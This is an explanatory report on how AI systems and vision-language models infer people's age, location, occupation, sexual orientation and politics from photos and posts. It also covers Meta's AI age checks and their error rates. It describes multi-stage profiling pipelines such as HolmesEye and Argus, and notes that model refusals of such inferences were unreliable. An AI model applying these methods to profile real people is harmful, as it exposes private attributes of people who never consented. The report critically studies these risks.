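The random errors are also less independent than the formula assumes. Nine pictures of Joanna from one party have the same lighting, make-up and hairstyle, so they may provide little more evidence than one. Nine pictures from different months are much better evidence. But if she uses the same smoothing filter on all of them, its effect becomes part of the bias.

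### Combining faces with profile fields

When a profile picture doesn't show a usable face, a program can estimate age from other parts of the profile. Mei, Xiao and colleagues, in *Image and Attribute Based Convolutional Neural Network Inference Attacks in Social Networks*, built a program that does this for Sina Weibo, a Chinese social network. If the program finds exactly one face, it combines the facial features with nine profile fields, including gender, location, registration year and number of posts. If it finds no face or several, it uses only the fields. It then chooses one of 18 five-year age bands.

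The researchers needed people whose ages they could check, so they chose 2,030 public figures with entries in the online encyclopedia Baidu Baike. They trained the program on nine tenths of these people and tested it on the rest, repeating this until everyone had been in a test group.

| Evidence | Correct age band |
|---|---|
| Profile fields only | 41.78% |
| Photo only | 79.55% |
| Photo and profile fields | 85.34% |
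| Whole system, with or without a face | 78.00% |

The photos were clear portraits from the encyclopedia, not the pictures these people used on Weibo. The overall figure would be lower on a network where many profiles don't show a face. If only 49% of profiles showed one, as on Twitter, the rates in the table would give about 63%.

The result for photos alone also looks too good. In NIST's tests, even strong programs had MAEs of roughly 2.5 years for young adults. With errors of that size, a program would place only about half of people in the right five-year band, assuming their ages are spread evenly within it. Getting 80% right would require an average error of about one year. A program trained on about 1,800 people seems unlikely to be that accurate, particularly since an encyclopedia portrait may be several years old.

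The 41.78% accuracy for profile fields is weaker than it seems, too. Mei and colleagues compare it with the 5.56% expected from random guessing among 18 bands, but public figures are not spread evenly between the ages of 5 and 95. They also report a kappa score, which allows for answers that would be correct by chance. Their score was 0.05, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. This implies that random guesses using each band as often as the program did would have been right about 39% of the time, so the profile fields alone revealed very little about age.

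### Sexual orientation and politics

Researchers have also tried to infer attributes much less obviously connected to the face. In the most controversial attempt, *Deep Neural Networks Are More Accurate Than Humans at Detecting Sexual Orientation From Facial Images* (2018), Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski collected 35,326 photos of 14,776 white Americans from a dating site, half of them gay and half straight according to the partners they were looking for. They used an existing face recognition program to convert each face into a list of numbers, then trained a simple statistical model to predict orientation from those numbers.

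Given one photo each of a gay man and a straight man, the model picked the gay man 81% of the time. For women, it was right 71% of the time. With five photos per person, it was right 91% of the time for men and 83% for women. Human judges were right 61% of the time for men and 54% for women.

These are AUC scores, so they don't mean that the model would label 91% of men correctly. Wang and Kosinski considered a group of 1,000 men, of whom 70 were gay. Of the 100 men the model rated most likely to be gay, 47 were gay and 53 were straight.

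Wang and Kosinski suggested that hormones before birth might influence both face shape and sexual orientation. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Alexander Todorov and Margaret Mitchell (2018) disagreed in *Do Algorithms Reveal Sexual Orientation or Just Expose Our Stereotypes?*, arguing that the model could have relied on grooming, glasses and camera angle. For example, a man who holds his phone low will seem to have a larger jaw. The three surveyed 8,000 Americans about their appearance. In pairs of one lesbian and one straight woman, they could identify the straight woman 63% of the time by choosing the one who wore eyeshadow and tossing a coin if both or neither did. Six more yes-or-no questions raised this to 70%, almost the same as the model's result from one photo.

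In their defence, Wang and Kosinski pointed out that face recognition software is meant to ignore passing details such as lighting and expression. Their model also scored 75% for men and 63% for women from the outline of the face alone. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because the camera angle changes the outline too. They argued more convincingly that if ordinary profile photos reveal sexual orientation, people's privacy is at risk whether the software relies on jaw shape or facial hair.

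John Leuner (2019) repeated the work in *A Replication Study*, with 20,910 new photos from dating sites. His version of the model was right 68% of the time for men and 77% for women, so women were now easier to classify. He then blurred the faces until little more than colour and brightness remained, and still got 63% and 72%, so most of the accuracy evidently didn't depend on facial detail. However, deliberate changes to make-up, glasses, facial hair and head position didn't alter the models' predictions much, which counts against the simplest versions of the objection.

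Kosinski (2021) then studied politics in *Facial Recognition Technology Can Expose Political Orientation From Naturalistic Facial Images*, using photos of more than a million Facebook and dating site users in the United States, Canada and Britain. Given one liberal and one conservative, his program told them apart 72% of the time, compared with 55% for people. Some of this accuracy came from age, gender and ethnicity, but the program was still right for 69% of pairs who matched on all three. Pose explained part of the rest. Liberals tended to face the camera more directly, for instance, and the program got 58% of pairs right from head position alone.

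To remove such clues, Kosinski, Khambatta and Wang (2024) photographed 591 people in a laboratory, with neutral expressions and the same pose and lighting. After they adjusted for age, gender and ethnicity, the program's predictions correlated with people's political views at 0.22, and human judges did about as well, at 0.21. If views are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.22 would mean correctly telling a liberal from a conservative about 60% of the time. The drop from 69% suggests that how people present themselves in profile photos matters a good deal, although the program might also have done worse because it had fewer examples to train on.

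Faces alone thus seem to be only weak evidence of political views, too weak to infer much about any one person. Someone using Joanna's own photos would also have clues from her hair, clothes and pose, though the EU's AI Act bans some systems that infer political opinions or sexual orientation from biometric data.

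## What AI models infer from scenes and photo collections

A vision-language model (VLM) can infer facts about Joanna from a photo she isn't in. A VLM is a general AI model that takes images and text and answers in text. Unlike the face programs, it needs no special training to estimate ages or occupations. Its general training on pictures and text enables it to identify things like student rooms, nurses' uniforms and football badges and infer what they usually mean, so it can answer questions about almost any attribute.

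Suppose Joanna posts a picture of her kitchen to ask for advice about shelves. A rota on the fridge suggests shift work, a lanyard on the door has a hospital's logo, and the plug sockets are British. From these details, a VLM can conclude that she probably works at that hospital and lives nearby.

The same model can also read any caption Joanna wrote. *Demographic Inference from Social Media Data with Multimodal Foundation Models* (2025) explains how models such as GPT-5 and Gemini combine a user's name, posts and profile picture to estimate age, gender and race.

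### Rooms and objects on Reddit

In *Private Attribute Inference from Images with Vision-Language Models*, Tömekçe, Vero and colleagues (2024) carried out the first systematic test of what these models infer from ordinary pictures. They collected images from Reddit, where people post under pseudonyms, favouring images that didn't show people. One image showed a student room with the logo of the Green Bay Packers, an American football team, on the wall. GPT-4V, the strongest of the seven models tested, inferred that the occupant lived in Wisconsin.

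The researchers labelled the images themselves. They could search the web but not read anything else the poster had written, and they recorded only what they could reliably infer. They then read each poster's last 100 comments and dropped any label the comments contradicted, which left 554 labels.

| Attribute | Labels | GPT-4V correct |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 128 | 94.5% |
| Place shown in the photo | 92 | 79.3% |
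| Age | 82 | 74.4% |
| Income | 82 | 46.3% |
| Home location | 77 | 87.0% |
| Education | 36 | 77.8% |
| Occupation | 31 | 77.4% |
| Has a partner | 26 | 69.2% |
| All | 554 | 77.6% |

About nine-tenths of the labels came from images that showed no part of a person, and GPT-4V still got 76.4% of them right. It got 88.9% of the rest right, which came from images that showed some part of someone, such as a hand or a reflection.

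The labels are guesses, though. Comments that never mention age can't contradict a wrong age, so some wrong labels probably remained, and a model that made the same mistake as the labeller got credit for it. The researchers also left out everything they couldn't infer. The 77.6% therefore measures how often GPT-4V agreed with careful people on questions those people could answer, not how often an ordinary photo reveals its owner's age.

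The rule for age was also lenient. Both the label and the model's answer were ranges, and the answer counted as correct if the two overlapped by more than half. If a labeller put Joanna between 25 and 35 and the model's answer was 29 to 39, the ranges would share six years out of ten. The answer would count as correct even though Joanna is 27, which is outside the model's range. With only 82 age labels, the 74.4% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points, and the main results include no baseline.

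The difference in cost is harder to dispute. Labelling took the researchers about 40 hours, worth roughly $1,400 at their institution's rates, while GPT-4V processed the whole set in five minutes for $12, making it 480 times faster and about 117 times cheaper. The comparison is a little unfair to the humans, who also had to build the dataset, but the model would still be far ahead if their time and cost were cut to a tenth. A determined person could always have studied one stranger's photos this closely, but doing it to thousands of strangers used to cost too much.

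Commercial models refuse some of these questions, but Tömekçe and colleagues found the refusals unreliable. The best freely downloadable model got 66.4% of the labels right.

The seven models ranked in nearly the same order as on a general test of visual understanding. The researchers concluded that general improvements alone would let later models infer more, and results for location have since supported this conclusion.

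### Where someone took a photo

Jin, Li and Sun (2026), in *VeilLens*, asked four newer models to locate 500 street images from 18 European cities.

| Model | Within 0.5 km | Within 10 km |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41.6% | 70.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.2% | 74.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.8% | 46.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.4% | 39.8% |

Gemini 3 Flash placed more than two and a half times as many images within half a kilometre of their true location as Gemini 2.5 Flash did. But the images came from car-mounted cameras, so they show streets, shopfronts and road signs, and most personal photos contain far fewer clues to location. The test images also belong to a public dataset, so the models may have seen them in training.

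*Evaluation of Geolocation Capabilities of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 was much more accurate than non-experts at identifying where privacy-sensitive photos were taken.

The 87% for home location in the Reddit test includes answers that got only the country right. GPT-4V matched the full detail of the label, usually a city or state, in 58.4% of cases. This rose to about 65% when it could enlarge parts of the image to see small details. In one photo of a kitchen, for example, enlarging a piece of paper showed that it was a Colorado tax form.

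As with place names in hashtags, a correct location may still be a holiday destination and not the person's home.

### HolmesEye and ten photos of one person

Many photos contain no useful clue on their own, so researchers began to test what a model can infer from several photos of the same person. *The Eye of Sherlock Holmes* describes HolmesEye, a system that infers twelve attributes from ten photos. They range from age, sex and region to daily routine, income, occupation and personality type. A VLM looks at the pictures, and a language model reasons about what the VLM reports:

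1. The VLM describes each photo separately.
2. It compares the photos in groups of three, looking for things that recur or differ.
3. The language model sorts these notes by attribute and makes a first guess at each one.
4. If it lacks evidence for an attribute, it writes a follow-up question, and the VLM looks through all ten photos again for an answer.
5. The language model combines the first guesses with any new answers and decides on the final profile.

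In Joanna's case, the first stage might record a lanyard in one photo and an empty bus stop at dawn in another. Neither detail reveals much alone, but the second stage might detect that she wears the same lanyard at the bus stop, which suggests she is on her way to an early shift. The language model could then query the collection for photos of a uniform.

Groups of three photos worked better than groups of two, five or seven. Larger groups gave the VLM more photos to compare, but it reasoned less well about them. Removing any one stage, counting the last two as one, lowered the average score by four to six points. Without the comparisons between photos, the score for occupation fell from 94.3% to 79.6%, perhaps because a job shows mainly in details that recur across photos.

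The researchers tested HolmesEye on PAPI, a dataset they built by recruiting 251 volunteers from 31 occupations. Each volunteer supplied ten photos and reported their own attributes. HolmesEye, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, averaged 90.5% accuracy, compared with 75.5% for human judges, who could use search engines.

| Attributes | Human judges | HolmesEye |
|---|---|---|
| Age, sex and region | 86.3% | 94.6% |
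| Health and habits | 78.9% | 89.8% |
| Occupation, income and spending | 69.3% | 92.3% |
| Personality and social life | 67.5% | 85.6% |
| Average | 75.5% | 90.5% |
| Time per person | 11 min 29 s | 3 min 23 s |

Most of HolmesEye's lead came from working in stages. When the researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet all the photos and asked directly for the attributes, it averaged 79.7%, only about four points more than the humans.

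They also used this simpler method to test the effect of more photos. Claude's average was 62.2% with five photos, 72.5% with seven, 79.7% with ten and 80.1% with eleven. The other three models followed the same pattern. The gain seems to level off after ten photos, but the evidence for this is weak because the test added only one photo beyond ten.

### Why 90.5% overstates the risk

PAPI's labels are better than those in the Reddit test because the volunteers knew their own ages and jobs. The photos are its weak point because the researchers asked the volunteers to choose pictures that subtly reflected their attributes, then checked that the two matched. Every set should therefore contain clues to the answers, unlike ten random photos from Joanna's phone.

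Some volunteers supplied similar public images instead of their own, to protect their privacy. A nurse replacing her own photo would probably pick a typical hospital scene, which may be easier to recognise than the original.

The percentages for age, region, occupation and personality type are average similarity scores, not shares of correct answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which also made the best guesses, gave each guess 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1 depending on how similar it was to the truth. HolmesEye's 96.1% for age could mean that 84% of its guesses scored 1 and the rest scored 0.75. That percentage can't be converted into an error in years.

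Partial credit can make a poor method look good. If a test has five equally common income levels and deducts a quarter of a mark for each level a guess is off, always guessing the middle level would score 70% without looking at any photos.

Another problem with the human comparison is that the judges and HolmesEye may have been scored on different groups of people. The judges saw 50 of the 251 people, but HolmesEye's figures in that comparison exactly match its averages for all 251, which would be a coincidence if it had been scored on the same 50. The photo-count test also used 50 people, and all four models' scores with ten photos exactly match their scores for the full dataset.

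Measured accuracy at inferring income depends heavily on the test. HolmesEye scored 93.6% on PAPI, while GPT-4V got 46.3% right in the Reddit test. In *Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks* (2025), which used invented profiles, every model scored below 6 out of 100. The models and scoring rules also differ, but hardly enough to explain the gap. The models in the PAPI study also tended to overestimate people's social and economic status.

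The researchers also compared a VLM with a conventional age model, using one simple question and all ten photos. The VLM scored 70.2% and the conventional model 56.4%. The researchers considered age the fairest attribute for this comparison, but the conventional model works from faces, and most of the PAPI photos show only indirect clues. The result is good evidence that a VLM can use clothes and surroundings when no clear face is available, but it provides little evidence about which model is better at judging age from a face.

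*When a Zero-Shooter Cheats* (2026) found that VLMs estimate age from faces less accurately when they have memorised who the person is. Tests on photos of celebrities may therefore be a poor guide to how well a model would estimate the age of someone it hasn't memorised, such as Joanna.

### Personal videos

Videos contain many more images than a set of ten photos and also show how people move and behave. For *The Pervasive Blind Spot*, 58 people in China contributed 508 everyday videos they had already published. The researchers asked several VLMs and 60 human judges to infer seven attributes of each video's creator, including which of six age bands they were in.

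The study concludes that VLMs are superhuman at this, but, as with occupation, its highest scores come from models that often answered "unknown". The table shows some of the models' results on age. The last column is the product of the other two, so every "unknown" counts as a miss.

| | Gave an answer | Right when answering | Right for all videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judges | 100% | 55.7% | 55.7% |
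| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 72.8% | 48% |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 84.0% | 51.4% | 43% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 70.4% | 55.4% | 39% |
| Qwen-VL-Plus | 96.0% | 38.9% | 37% |

The humans did best by this count, but the right count depends on how the answers will be used. "Unknown" doesn't help someone who wants to know Joanna's age, but a company searching a million accounts for people of a certain age can ignore the unknowns and use the rest, so it might well prefer Gemini.

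One model placed 54.3% of creators in the right age band from full videos, compared with 46.9% from single frames. Shuffling the frames barely changed the result for age, so the benefit of video seems to come from seeing more of the scene. For marital status, shuffling cut accuracy from 72% to 61%, perhaps because the order of events helps show how people behave towards each other.

The models often gave doubtful reasons for their answers, so a plausible explanation is not good grounds for trusting an answer. One model inferred that the person filming was a woman because the camera moved slowly over railings and reflections in water, and that she was single because nobody else appeared. Models also often cited mobile phones as evidence, although phones tended to make their answers less accurate.

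### Reconstructing a life from an album

A phone's photo library can cover years, and much of what it reveals is about people other than its owner. *PAL-Bench* tests whether AI systems can work out who those people are and infer facts about the owner. Its 50 synthetic albums average 733 photos each. Software captioned the photos, read any visible text and grouped the faces. The AI systems received only this information, along with dates and rough locations.

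Only about 13% of the photos contain important evidence, and the clues to a single fact about the owner are spread over a year on average. To identify the owner's partner, for example, a system might have to connect three photos. The first shows a restaurant booking with the name Darius. Two months later, an unnamed man appears at dinner with the owner. Five months after that, the same man appears with a card that reads "Happy Birthday Darius".

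A model given a compressed version of the whole album at once recovered 40% of the facts about the owner. The best system, the researchers' own PAL-TRACE, recovered 61%. It first identifies the recurring people, and later steps can't change those identifications.

Even PAL-TRACE was much worse at identifying people. It found 48% of the recurring people and matched 56% of those to the right face, so it found and correctly matched only about a quarter of them. Among the people it matched correctly, it identified their relationship to the owner 84% of the time.

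On a social network, photo tags would remove much of this difficulty, because a system wouldn't need clues such as a birthday card to match names to faces.

Real albums would probably reveal less about their owners than these synthetic ones. Ten volunteers each checked 200 of their own photos, and typically 17% contained readable text, compared with 82% in PAL-Bench. Text was the systems' main source of facts about the owner. When the researchers removed all of it, PAL-TRACE's score fell from 61% to 34%. When they removed the text from a quarter of the photos containing it, along with some captions, locations and faces, the score fell by two points, but those albums still had far more text than the volunteers' did.

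The volunteers also each listed twelve facts about themselves and noted which photos would reveal them. Of these 120 facts, 101 required several photos and 94 depended on sensitive ones. The typical volunteer considered only 21% of their photos suitable to share publicly. An app with access to Joanna's photo library could therefore infer much more about her than a stranger could from her posts alone.

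Ordinary photo search can use the same techniques. *PhotoBench* (2026), a test of photo search on real albums, groups faces to map the owner's social circle and sorts the photos into a timeline of events. These steps help a program find "the dinner with my old boss", but they also produce a fairly complete account of the owner's life.

### Clues spread across an account

In *What Your Posts Reveal*, Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested what AI systems could infer from 50 invented accounts with ten posts each. To make the accounts realistic, they studied how 318 real users of Instagram and the Chinese network Rednote gave away information. The invented posts revealed 781 attributes but stated only 8% of them outright. Another 63% required clues from more than one post.

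| Method | Attributes recovered |
|---|---|
| Text only | 34% |
| Each post separately, with images | 49% |
| HolmesEye's approach | 54% |
| One AI agent with search tools | 63% |
| Argus | 71% |

Argus, the researchers' system, lists tentative conclusions and looks for further evidence before accepting any. For instance, if part of a street name appears in a delivery screenshot, Argus can leave the address undecided until another post supports it. An ordinary agent often noticed the same clues but failed to connect them. *MultiPriv* (2025), which tested more than 50 VLMs on 36 attributes, likewise found that the risk comes mainly from the models' reasoning and less from what they can see.

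HolmesEye's 54% here and its 90.5% on PAPI use different scoring rules, but the gap is another sign that PAPI's photos were unusually revealing.

Argus's 71% also overstates how well it did. An answer counted if it was right at any level of detail, so naming the right country could count even when the posts revealed an address. When Peng and colleagues adjusted for detail and gave sensitive facts more weight, Argus scored 0.55 out of 1. The score covers only attributes that the posts revealed, so false claims about anything else did not lower it. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the models Argus used, had also written the users' profiles and planned the clues, which may have made the clues easier for Argus to find.

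Argus also used GPT-5.5. None of these studies tested the strongest models available in December 2026, which can probably infer more.

### Harmless details in combination

The individual facts that such systems infer are often trivial. Many people know that Joanna is a nurse, and she wouldn't mind a stranger knowing it. But several such facts together can single her out. In an invented city of 500,000 people, each new detail shrinks the group she could belong to:

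| Known about Joanna | People who match |
|---|---|
| Lives in the city | 500,000 |
| Woman | 250,000 |
| Aged 25 to 29 | 20,000 |
| Nurse | 400 |
| Lives near a particular park | 40 |

Tsaprazlis, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Privacy*, cite a well-known estimate that postcode, birth date and gender are enough to identify 87% of Americans. They propose rating photos by the combined risk of everything in them, and sort details into four levels:

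- Level 1 details identify someone on their own, such as a recognisable face or a passport number.
- Level 2 details are sensitive or need only a little more information to identify someone, such as a medical condition or a full name.
- Level 3 details are harmless alone but risky together. They include age, gender, occupation and clues to location.
- Level 4 details are mostly harmless, such as belongings or the inside of a home.

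Each photo gets a score from 0 to 1, and a detail from a higher level always outweighs any number of details from lower levels. A photo showing only a very common full name scores at least 0.514, which is more than a photo revealing several level 3 details can score, even if those details together identify the person. This seems to contradict the researchers' argument about combined risk.

They also asked eight VLMs to rate the privacy risk of photos. Without guidance, even the best models rated it too low by the framework's standard, Gemini 3 Flash by 0.17 on average and GPT-5.2 by 0.20. Explaining the four levels removed most of this bias, but both models still had trouble with photos whose risk came from a combination of ordinary details. If Joanna asks such a model whether a picture is safe to post, it may therefore understate the risk.

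Combining inferred details also combines their errors. In the Reddit test, GPT-4V was right 94.5% of the time for sex, 74.4% for age, 77.4% for occupation and 58.4% for the detailed home location. If these errors were independent, it would get all four right only 32% of the time:

0.945 × 0.744 × 0.774 × 0.584 = 0.32

About two times in three, then, the 400 matching people would not include Joanna.

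## How platforms use these signals to assign ages

Many of a platform's rules depend on a user's age, but users often enter false birth dates. Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook, requires users to be at least 13 and puts those under 18 in restricted Teen Accounts. Since 10 December 2025, platforms in Australia have had to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts, according to Daily Pioneer's *Meta expands AI age checks on Instagram to identify teenagers worldwide* (2026).

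Ben, another invented user, is 15 but has a profile age of 18, because he joined Instagram at ten by claiming to be 13. Meta needs other evidence of his age to put him in a Teen Account, and it has plenty, including the friends list and photos that he has hidden from strangers.

### The clues Meta uses

Meta's *New AI-Powered Age Assurance Measures to Place Teens in Age-Appropriate Experiences*, a blog post of 5 May 2026, describes two tasks: finding children under 13 and removing their accounts, and finding teenagers who have entered an adult birth date and moving them to Teen Accounts.

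Meta's AI searches whole profiles for clues that a user is a child, such as birthday celebrations and mentions of school grades. It looks in posts, comments, bios and captions, so a friend's birthday greeting can count as evidence too. Meta was extending the search to more of Instagram Reels, Instagram Live and Facebook Groups.

Meta also estimates age from which posts people like, comment on or linger over, who their friends are and what time of day they log in, according to Fortune (2026). For example, someone who is offline during school hours is likely to be of school age.

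That last clue is weak on its own. Joanna, the 27-year-old nurse, leaves her phone in a locker during day shifts, so on many weekdays she is offline at the same hours as Ben. Ben's pattern becomes more distinctive over a year because he is online at noon throughout the school holidays. His friends are even better evidence, since many are in his class and some have given their real ages. School classes were similarly useful in the New York study.

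In May, Meta added visual analysis, in which AI scans photos and videos for signs of a person's age. This is most useful for accounts with little text. Meta expected that combining text and image analysis would significantly increase the number of under-age accounts it removes, but gave no figures. Visual analysis was then running only in selected countries.

A child in a photo isn't necessarily the account's owner, as Joanna's pictures of her nephew show. Meta says its AI doesn't identify the people in a photo, which seems to rule out looking for the face that appears most often. Meta could still use captions, photo tags or comments addressed to the owner. It doesn't explain in the post how it tells owners from other people, or how much weight it gives each clue.

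Other users can also report an account they think belongs to a child. Meta uses AI alongside human reviewers to assess these reports, and says that in its own tests this was faster and more accurate than human review alone.

### What happens to a flagged account

If Meta decides that a user may be under 13, it deactivates the account. The user then has to prove their age, or Meta deletes the account. Meta is also trying to stop people it suspects of being under 13 from opening new accounts.

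When Meta judges a user to be 13 to 17, it keeps the account active but changes its settings. Teen Accounts are private by default and limit who can contact the user and what content they see. According to Meta's guide for parents, *Facebook and Messenger Teen Accounts*, teenagers on Facebook must also review posts they are tagged in before these appear on their profiles. This gives Ben some protection against tagged posts, the kind of evidence that may have led Meta to put him in a Teen Account.

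The restrictions will soon become much stricter in the United States. In August 2026, Meta settled a case brought by state attorneys general over harm to young users. The judgment requires Meta to cut teenagers off after two hours a day, lock them out overnight and hide like counts by default, according to PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site. Meta has six months to make these changes, which will also place tighter limits on adults it mistakes for teenagers.

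Users need evidence from outside their profile to contest a result. When someone tries to change their birth date from under 18 to over 18, Meta asks for an identity document or a facial age estimate from the company Yoti. An adult in a Teen Account presumably has to do the same. The face check is quicker, but if Meta's visual analysis flagged a 20-year-old because she looks 16, Yoti's program may well make the same mistake, and she will then need to show her ID.

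### From "bone structure" to "general visual patterns"

Meta's public description of the visual analysis changed during 2026. An earlier PPC Land (2026) report noted that the original May announcement gave height and bone structure as examples of the physical clues the AI looked for. Meta said even then that the analysis was not facial recognition.

On 31 July, Meta added a correction to the post, saying that the AI "does not use biometric data", creates no facial fingerprints and doesn't identify anyone in a photo. Meta said the AI has learnt to recognise "general visual patterns" that suggest someone in the picture is under age. The post no longer mentions height or bone structure.

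Meta called this a correction to the post and announced no change to the software. The two descriptions may also be compatible. A neural network trained to recognise children will probably learn to use body proportions, whether or not its developers design it to, and it can do so without measuring any particular bone. "General visual patterns" could therefore include much of what people would call height and bone structure.

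The original wording continued to appear in news coverage after the correction. Fortune quoted it in September, and Daily Pioneer still gave height and bone structure as examples in November.

By then, Meta had also greatly expanded its search for teenagers with adult birth dates:

| Date | Where Meta looks for teenagers with adult birth dates |
|---|---|
| Before May 2026 | Instagram in the US, Australia, Canada and the UK |
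| May 2026 | Also Instagram in 27 EU countries and Brazil, and Facebook in the US |
| June 2026 (planned in May) | Also Facebook in the UK and the EU |
| 9 November 2026 | Instagram worldwide |
| Later in 2026 (planned) | Also Threads |

The November expansion applies to users Meta suspects are under 18. It could move millions more teenagers into Teen Accounts, according to Husain in *Instagram to use AI to detect teens hiding their age*. Meta's May post discusses visual analysis only as a way to find children under 13, so the worldwide launch doesn't necessarily mean that Meta now scans every Instagram user's photos for signs of age.

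### The dispute over biometric data

Meta argues that it uses no biometric data because it estimates people's ages without recognising who they are. This fits the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, which treats data about a person's physical characteristics as biometric only if it allows or confirms their unique identification. A program that only estimates whether someone is a child doesn't meet that condition.

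The EU's AI Act defines biometric data more broadly because it leaves out the condition about identification. Its introductory text gives age as an example of a category to which a biometric system might assign people. A program that classifies someone as a child from their face or body could therefore be processing biometric data under the Act without identifying the child. This makes Meta's statement doubtful under the AI Act, though it is defensible under another EU law.

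Meta also has a financial reason to be careful with the word. It previously agreed to pay Texas $1.4 billion over facial recognition data, according to ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta settlement built an age-assurance architecture and gave Meta a release*.

Nina Kolleck, who studies education and socialisation at Potsdam University, told the German broadcaster DW that Meta would have to build extensive data profiles before it could find and remove children under 13. This objection is harder to answer than the legal one, because Meta can't tell in advance which accounts belong to children and so has to examine adults' accounts as well. Joanna gave her real birth date and broke no rule, but the program may still analyse her photos and her friends' comments to check her age.

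### YouTube and Discord

YouTube's owner, Google, began using AI in 2025 to tell adults from minors by their watch histories, according to Fortune. This works even for someone who never posts a photo and has no friends on the service. Joanna's YouTube history shows what she chose to watch, whereas most of the evidence about her on Instagram comes from other people.

Watch history can mislead in the same way as the nephew's photos. If he watches cartoons on Joanna's account every weekend, YouTube may infer that one user likes both cartoons and nursing lectures. A 16-year-old who mostly watches documentaries may look like an adult. Viewing habits are probably least useful close to the age limit, since 17- and 18-year-olds watch much the same videos.

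When users of the messaging service Discord appealed decisions about their age, a contractor reviewed photos of their government IDs. In October 2025, Discord disclosed that a breach of the contractor's system may have exposed the ID photos of roughly 70,000 users. ComplexDiscovery notes that this figure excludes users whom the breach affected in other ways.

### Targets but no error rates

Meta published no accuracy figures with its May announcement, as eWeek's *Meta Launches AI Age Checks for Teens Without Accuracy Data* (2026) pointed out. It did say that its search for teenagers had moved millions of accounts into Teen Accounts. Judging how well the method works would also require knowing how many of those accounts belonged to adults, or at least how many appeals succeeded, because a less accurate program might well have moved more accounts.

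The August settlement does contain numbers, though they are targets. They limit the share of 13- to 17-year-olds whom Meta may mistake for adults:

| Method | Ages 13 to 15 | Ages 16 and 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial method, within a year | 3% | 10% |
| Meta's own method, first year | 7% | 14% |
| Meta's own method, second year | 5% | 10% |

The agreement calls these false positive rates because a "positive" result here means that the user is classified as an adult. The limits are higher for 16- and 17-year-olds because they are hard to tell from 18-year-olds. The agreement also gives Meta's own methods more leeway than commercial ones, but if Meta uses a certified commercial method, runs it as tested and meets the other conditions, the agreement presumes that it has complied.

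These ceilings don't limit how many adults Meta may mistake for teenagers, so a program that classed every user as a teenager would still comply.

The percentage missed also depends on which teenagers the calculation includes. Suppose 200,000 teenagers on a platform give their real ages and 50,000 claim to be adults. If the platform misses 10,000 of those claiming to be adults, it has missed 20% of the teenagers it was looking for, but only 4% of all teenagers. The 20% figure would exceed every limit in the table, while the 4% figure would exceed only the 3% limit.

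New York has set its own limits under the SAFE for Kids Act, ranging from 0.1% for children aged seven and under to 15% for 17-year-olds. The rule takes effect on 25 January 2027. ComplexDiscovery warns against ranking the two sets of limits because they exclude different cases. Meta's figures exclude people who cheat the method. New York's main standard excludes people who refuse to provide data and people whose results are inconclusive, although a second standard counts the inconclusive results.

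An accredited outside organisation must test each of Meta's methods every year, and an independent auditor will report to a committee of attorneys general. These checks should produce more evidence, but the public may not see the detailed results. For now, outsiders have little evidence to answer Ofcom's doubts about systems that infer age from behaviour.

### A worked example with a million accounts

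Even a fairly accurate program can flag more adults than teenagers, because there are far more adults. Suppose 5% of one million accounts that state an adult age really belong to teenagers. A program that catches 80% of those teenagers and wrongly flags 5% of the adults would flag 40,000 teenagers and 47,500 adults.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teenagers | 40,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
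| Adults | 47,500 | 902,500 | 950,000 |
| Total | 87,500 | 912,500 | 1,000,000 |

The program flags 87,500 accounts and moves them to Teen Accounts, but only 40,000 of them, about 46%, belong to teenagers. The platform could truthfully announce that it had placed 87,500 accounts under teenage protections, even though more than half belong to adults.

A teenager in this example is 16 times as likely as an adult to be flagged (80% against 5%), but adults outnumber teenagers 19 to 1. The odds that a flagged account belongs to a teenager are therefore 16 to 19. Further evidence can change these odds. If a flagged account also mentions homework, which flagged teenagers are five times as likely as flagged adults to do, the odds rise to 80 to 19, or a probability of about 81%.

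The program's overall accuracy is 94.25%, slightly below the 95% baseline of calling everyone an adult.

The results depend heavily on how cautious the program is and how many teenagers there are to find:

| Teenagers among the accounts | Teenagers caught | Adults wrongly flagged | Accounts flagged | Teenagers among those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 5% | 87,500 | 46% |
| 5% | 80% | 1% | 49,500 | 81% |
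| 5% | 50% | 0.5% | 29,750 | 84% |
| 1% | 80% | 5% | 57,500 | 14% |

The second row describes a better program. The third could be the original program with a stricter threshold, which flags very few adults but misses half of the teenagers. In the last row, the program is unchanged but teenagers are rarer, so six out of seven flagged users are adults. The same problem arises with children under 13 if they make up a small share of users, and wrongly flagging someone as under 13 leads to deactivation.

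Some adults would be more likely than others to be wrongly flagged. Many of these adults would be 18 or 19, with friends still at school. Others might be teachers who write about Year 9, parents whose albums are full of birthday cakes, or people who look young.

The harm from each error depends on what the platform does with the account. If the program misses Ben, he keeps an adult account, where strangers can contact him more easily and the stricter content rules don't apply. If it flags Joanna, she has to accept a teenager's settings or prove that she is 27. For most adults this is probably a smaller harm than the one to Ben, which is an argument for accepting more wrong flags when the consequence is a Teen Account. The argument is weaker when the consequence is deactivation, because a shop owner wrongly suspected of being 12 may lose customers before the appeal succeeds.

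### Pressure to find children under 13

A few days before Meta's May announcement, the European Commission published preliminary findings that Meta had failed to prevent children under 13 from using Instagram and Facebook in the EU, DW reported. The findings aren't final, and Meta can contest them. PPC Land considered the timing of Meta's announcement no coincidence.

The Commission's complaint is about the children Meta misses. The simplest way to miss fewer is to flag accounts on weaker evidence, but that would also deactivate more accounts belonging to adults and older teenagers. Better evidence could reduce both errors, though collecting it would require more of the profiling that Kolleck objects to.

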